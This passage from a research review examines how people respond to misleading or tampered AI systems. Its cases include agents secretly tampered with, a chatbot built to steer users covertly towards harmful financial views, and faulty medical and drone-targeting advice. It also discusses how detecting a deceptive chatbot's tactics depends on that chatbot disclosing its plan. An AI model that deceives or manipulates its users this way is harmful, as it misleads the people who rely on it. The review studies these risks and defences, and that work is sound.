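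The alert helped most where people could easily check the work. Compared with the notice, it raised perception from 6% to 40% for cover letters and from 10% to 50% for web searches. For travel bookings and email, where checking took more effort, it raised perception only from 8% or 9% to 15%. The researchers conclude that a warning should interrupt people and make the problem easy to verify.

About 20 people did each task with the alert, so the results for individual tasks are imprecise. The difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance. A more serious problem is that the paper describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results tables list 183, 60 and 60. If the assignment was not random, something other than the warnings may explain part of the improvement.

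Participants who missed the tampering despite a reminder or an alert often said they now trusted AI more. They seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested more detailed warnings on 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot was secretly steering them towards a harmful view, such as one that favoured risky financial decisions. After the third reply, about half of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by labels on the tactics in its messages and what they might be for. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the harmful view than those of people who saw no labels. This is better evidence of protection than noticing the manipulation alone, although people who have just read that an adviser is manipulative may be reluctant to admit that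 it influenced them.

The labels were accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it recorded its tactic before writing each reply. A real deceiver would not share its plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers' labels matched only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched either researcher's.

Neither experiment shows what happens when warnings are wrong. Suppose someone has tampered with 1% of an agent's tasks, and an alert goes off in 90% of those and 5% of the rest. In 10,000 tasks, it would go off correctly 90 times and wrongly 495 times, so only about 15% of alerts would be genuine. People might soon learn to click past them. Smith and colleagues also had no group that received warnings about an honest chatbot, so the warnings might also have made people reject good advice.

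### Who became more cautious

According to the HAT-Lab abstract, over 90% of users who perceived risks reported more caution afterwards. In the detailed results, this figure covers only people who noticed the tampering in the two groups with reminders or alerts. The 120 people in those groups noticed something in about 81 tasks in total, so the figure describes at most 81 people, and probably fewer, because some must have noticed more than once. It leaves out most of the people the agents deceived.

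The caution was also self-reported. A final questionnaire asked participants whether they would be more cautious with AI agents in future, with yes, no and unsure as the options. The researchers write that finding a threat changes behaviour in a way that abstract warnings cannot, but they did not measure later behaviour, for example by giving participants another tampered agent to see whether they checked its work.

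People who noticed the tampering had trusted AI less from the start, and 81% of them had experienced problems with it before, compared with 65% of the others. They may have been more willing to promise caution whatever happened in the experiment.

Participants rated the tampering in the medical task as the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that people knew the task was risky but did not act more safely, which they call the "Awareness-Action Gap". This conclusion has a similar problem, because their sample questionnaire explains the manipulation before asking how severe it is. The ratings therefore show how people judged the danger after reading about it, and they may not have had it in mind while working.

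### What ChatGPT users say they do

*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and remembered receiving deceptive answers from it. The study defined deception broadly, without requiring intent. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (54%), outdated information (47%) and factual errors (40%).

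After these experiences, 54.1% kept using ChatGPT as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. Only 8.6% said they always checked its answers, while 44% did so occasionally. The survey probably understates how many people stop using ChatGPT, because it excluded anyone who had stopped more than six months earlier. It also left out everyone who had been misled without realising it, which is what happened in the large majority of cases in HAT-Lab.

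Zhan and colleagues then interviewed 12 of these people in early 2024. Eight were using ChatGPT less for the kind of task it had failed at, and three had not changed their habits. One person described avoiding tasks "where it's not doing great". This avoidance was more selective than the distrust in the betting game, which spread from one subject to another.

Trust fell for only four of the 12 interviewees. For some others, it had grown since they first used ChatGPT, as they came to see its advantages. Nine said they decided whether to check an answer by how much was at stake. People can follow this sensible rule only if they are able to check the answer. The one interviewee who claimed to examine almost every answer in detail also admitted to accepting answers on unfamiliar subjects as true.

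### Stated caution and measured behaviour

In HAT-Lab, people who said beforehand that they often checked AI output noticed the deception in 8.3% of tasks, compared with 8.2% for those who said they checked less often. Their reported caution did not match their behavior, as was also true of the people who rated themselves unlikely to follow an always-wrong adviser in real life just after following it.

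The coding experiment helps explain the mismatch, because Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what people checked. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but fixed the defect in only 28. Their checks often could not reveal the defect. In many cases they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to look over its own work. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35 and recognised it in 30. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

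Learning about their mistakes seems to have helped participants fix more of the hidden defects. Halfway through, they saw how their first three programs had performed, and the share they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, and their confidence hardly changed, but their checks led them to recognise more of the defects. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since there was no comparison group that didn't see the results.

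The caution that follows an obvious failure may fade quickly. When a hidden defect came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

The HAT-Lab researchers propose training people with simulated attacks in what they call a "security flight simulator". Many employers already run similar training for phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked the link immediately saw a page of advice.

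Employees who had clicked and seen the advice clicked on the next fake email 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Much of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these differences and for earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the advice raised a person's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people.

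Pages that used emotional or rule-of-thumb messages, or urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the increase, while pages that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger. These estimates come from statistically adjusted past records, so they are less certain than results from a randomised trial. But they measure what people did after being fooled, whereas the 90% figure from HAT-Lab measures what people who had noticed the attack said they would do.

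## Nurses, doctors and simulated drone operators given wrong advice

The people who worked through tampered agents often had no answer of their own to compare with the agent's. A nurse reading a patient's vital signs usually has one, so wrong advice has to overcome trained judgement. A study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 measured how far wrong advice can override that judgement. Its researchers describe the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

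In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They did well if they rated emergency patients high and the others low. For some cases, an AI early-warning tool showed them a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. Participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

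### How performance can be more than 100% worse

The researchers express each change relative to how well participants told emergency patients from the others without AI. In its simplest form, such a measure starts with *D*, the average concern for emergency patients minus the average concern for the rest. Then

Change = (*D* with AI − *D* without AI) / *D* without AI.

Suppose unaided nurses average 7 for emergency patients and 3 for the others, so that *D* is 4. If misleading predictions pull both averages to 5, *D* falls to zero and performance is 100% worse. If the averages become 4.6 for emergency patients and 5.4 for the others, *D* is −0.8 and performance is 120% worse, because the nurses now worry more about the patients who are safe. This fits the researchers' report that participants given misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

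The losses were larger than the gains, but that doesn't show that wrong predictions influence people more than right ones. In the example, perfect ratings of 10 and 1 would be only 125% better than unaided work, while completely reversed ratings would be 325% worse. The algorithm also struggled with cases that unaided nurses found easy, so its errors came where the nurses' performance had the most room to drop. These figures describe the extremes among ten cases, so they don't represent a typical shift on a ward.

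The researchers' main complaint is that averages can hide cases where an AI makes people perform worse. If an AI made nurses 60% better on nine cases and 110% worse on the tenth, the average would still show a 43% improvement.

Follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The researchers think the predictions changed how people assessed the patient in the first place. They don't blame laziness or a decision to leave the work to the AI.

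### Highlighting the data instead of giving a verdict

Some cases came with annotations that highlighted the vital signs relevant to the patient's condition. Adding these to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations without a prediction helped in some cases and harmed in others, as predictions did, but their effect was weaker.

An earlier experiment gave a more hopeful result. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased algorithm led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the biased advice was a descriptive flag that didn't recommend an action, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI.

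Flags and chart annotations both leave the person to draw their own conclusion. But an annotation also indicates which readings matter, and a nurse who looks mainly at those may reach the algorithm's conclusion without seeing it. This may be why the annotations still did some harm.

### Doctors with a faulty chatbot

A chatbot can give reasons for its diagnosis, so its user has more to question than a nurse who is shown only a percentage. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

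The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received its ordinary recommendations, which the researchers treated as error-free. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three doctors who did not know which group each answer came from then marked the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

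Doctors given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time for doctors given the faulty recommendations and 90.5% of the time for the others.

These averages cover all six patients, but the advice was wrong for only three. If the whole loss came from those three, it averaged about 28 points per patient. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been nearer 40 points. This is a rough upper estimate, because doctors who spotted an error may also have lost points by rejecting good advice about another patient.

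Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors worsened the doctors' performance through automation bias. But the comparison group had good AI advice and nobody worked without AI, so some of the gap reflects help that the misled doctors didn't get. They may have done no worse than they would have alone. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that bears on this question, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below baseline.

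A second trial tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. Beside each recommendation, they saw a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating, averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

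That is about half the loss in the first trial, although the two trials used different models and comparison groups. The design can't show which of the two cues helped, or whether doctors examined the flagged cases more closely or simply followed the light. The remedy may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. Another model might notice a serious mistake inserted into a sound answer, but models can make the same natural errors, as GPT-4 and Llama did when labelling the health conversations.

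### How far experience protects

The clearest comparison by experience comes from radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

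| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have known which readers could cope with wrong suggestions. Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Like the first trial of doctors, this study compared misleading suggestions with correct ones, so part of each group's gap in accuracy comes from the benefit of correct suggestions.

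In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. The nursing researchers, by contrast, say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but their study included only a dozen licensed nurses, so it could hardly settle the question.

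The patients were invented or historical, so wrong decisions could not harm them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A doctor who has to answer for a death may check the AI's advice more carefully, or may find it safer to agree with it.

### Random advice about whom to kill

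In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants act as drone operators. To make the stakes feel grave, the researchers first reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, the participant chose again, and then they either fired a missile or withdrew.

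The robot introduced itself by saying it could make mistakes. It disagreed with participants at random half the time, whether or not they were right. Participants did not learn the correct answers during the task.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Reports of a fall from about 70% to 50% come from these figures, which apply only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy over all rounds of the first experiment fell less, by about 9 points to roughly 63%.

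Participants reversed 58.3% of their answers after a disagreement in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. If the answers the robot disagreed with were typical, the first experiment's figures imply that people gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when challenged. They had some sense of when they were right, but not enough to resist uninformative advice. At the same rates, a robot that always argued for the wrong answer would have left them only about 34% accurate.

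The second experiment's figures are less consistent with each other. From a starting accuracy of 65%, people would have ended up at about 45% after disagreement if they had given up right and wrong answers equally often. The regression indicates that they kept right answers more often than wrong ones, which should have put accuracy above 45%, but the reported figure is 41.3%.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-size humanoid in the room was no more influential than a projection of it. Participants reversed 65.1% of answers when a plain machine showed its opinion in a text box, compared with 67.9% for an animated humanoid. Participants in the second experiment rated the robots' ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, which probably explains more of their deference than appearance does.

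### Confidence without accuracy

Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the robot's advice:

| What happened | Change in confidence, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Robot agreed, participant kept the answer | +16 | +16 |
| Robot disagreed, participant kept the answer | −9 | −8 |
| Robot disagreed, participant switched | About 0 | +4 |

People who switched had been less confident at the start than those who resisted (49 compared with 66 in the first experiment). Switching didn't make them much more confident. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they deferred to the AI while still unsure.

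The robot agreed and disagreed at random, so the 16-point rise had no basis. Weighting these changes by how often each occurred suggests that the robot left people about 6 points more confident and 9 points less accurate in the first experiment, and about 8 points more confident and 12 points less accurate in the second. The participants' confidence was therefore a misleading measure of how well the team was working. False agreement had a similar effect in the trivia games, where a second voice supporting a wrong answer led teams to keep it.

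The participants were students and online volunteers with no reported military training, and the researchers acknowledge that the memory test does not resemble real targeting. The experiment is better evidence about how people respond when they are unsure and get no feedback than about how soldiers respond.

### After the AI is switched off

If people are only deferring to a misleading AI, removing it should end the harm. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this with a simulated diagnosis in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants saw squares filled with dark and light "cells" and had to classify a sample as positive for an invented disease if, for example, most of its cells were dark. The AI classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly. It misclassified all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which people could classify easily on their own.

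In the first experiment, students misclassified 2.2 of those ten samples with the AI's labels on screen and 0.7 without. The next two experiments also had participants work unaided after the AI was switched off. In 2026 the same researchers repeated the procedure in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, adding various warnings. The table shows the share of the critical samples that people got wrong:

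| Experiment | What people heard about errors | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | Nothing | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, third | Nothing | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, first | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2026, first | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 2026, first | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2026, second | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| 2026, second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2026, third | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
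| 2026, third | General warning | 32% | 15% |

People who never had the AI got 5% of the critical samples wrong in the later phase of the second 2023 experiment and 6% in that of the third 2026 experiment. Measured against these rates, roughly 45% to 90% of unwarned participants' extra errors remained after the AI was removed, depending on the experiment. In the third 2023 experiment, the drop in errors was too small to rule out chance.

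Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start looking carefully again, or that they may have learned the AI's mistake as a rule. The second explanation seems more likely. Careless people should also have misjudged the mirror-image samples, which had 60% dark cells, but in the later phases of the 2023 experiments the formerly assisted groups got only 1% or 2% of those wrong. These groups also tended to classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells as the AI would have done. In the third experiment, they did so for an average of 3.7 out of 5 samples, compared with 2.7 among people who had not yet used the AI.

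In that experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. Practice didn't protect them either. People who first classified 40 samples alone got 7% of the critical ones wrong, then got 37% wrong once the AI began advising them.

Participants also varied widely around these averages. Scores were so spread out that many people must have made few or no errors while others copied the AI most of the time.

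The warnings helped, but less clearly than Vicente and Matute suggest. They recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, yet the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, the general warning barely reduced errors while the AI was on. Afterwards, the warned group's error rate was 15%, which was not significantly different from either the 6% of people who had never had the AI or the unwarned group's 24%. The warning may therefore have removed most of the inherited error or very little of it.

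Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong was also not enough to prevent mistakes. In the first of the 2026 experiments, the group that was told nothing about errors guessed the error rate most accurately (22%, when the true rate was 17%) but still made the most mistakes. They did not use their estimate to find out where the AI was wrong.

All of this happened in a single session of about 15 minutes, with only five or ten critical samples after the AI was switched off. The papers describe feedback on right and wrong answers only in the practice round, so participants had little chance to unlearn the error, and nobody retested them a day or a week later.

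Other work suggests that the effect extends beyond coloured squares. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in only about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, but interacting with it still made their judgements more biased. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI's predictions unintentionally changed how they made decisions.

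Even good AI advice can leave people worse off, because they may lose skill through lack of practice. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented such a decline among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. Switching off the AI would expose both lost skill and any wrong rules a doctor had learned from it. Doctors with either problem need more unaided cases, but those who learned a wrong rule also need to be told which answers were wrong.
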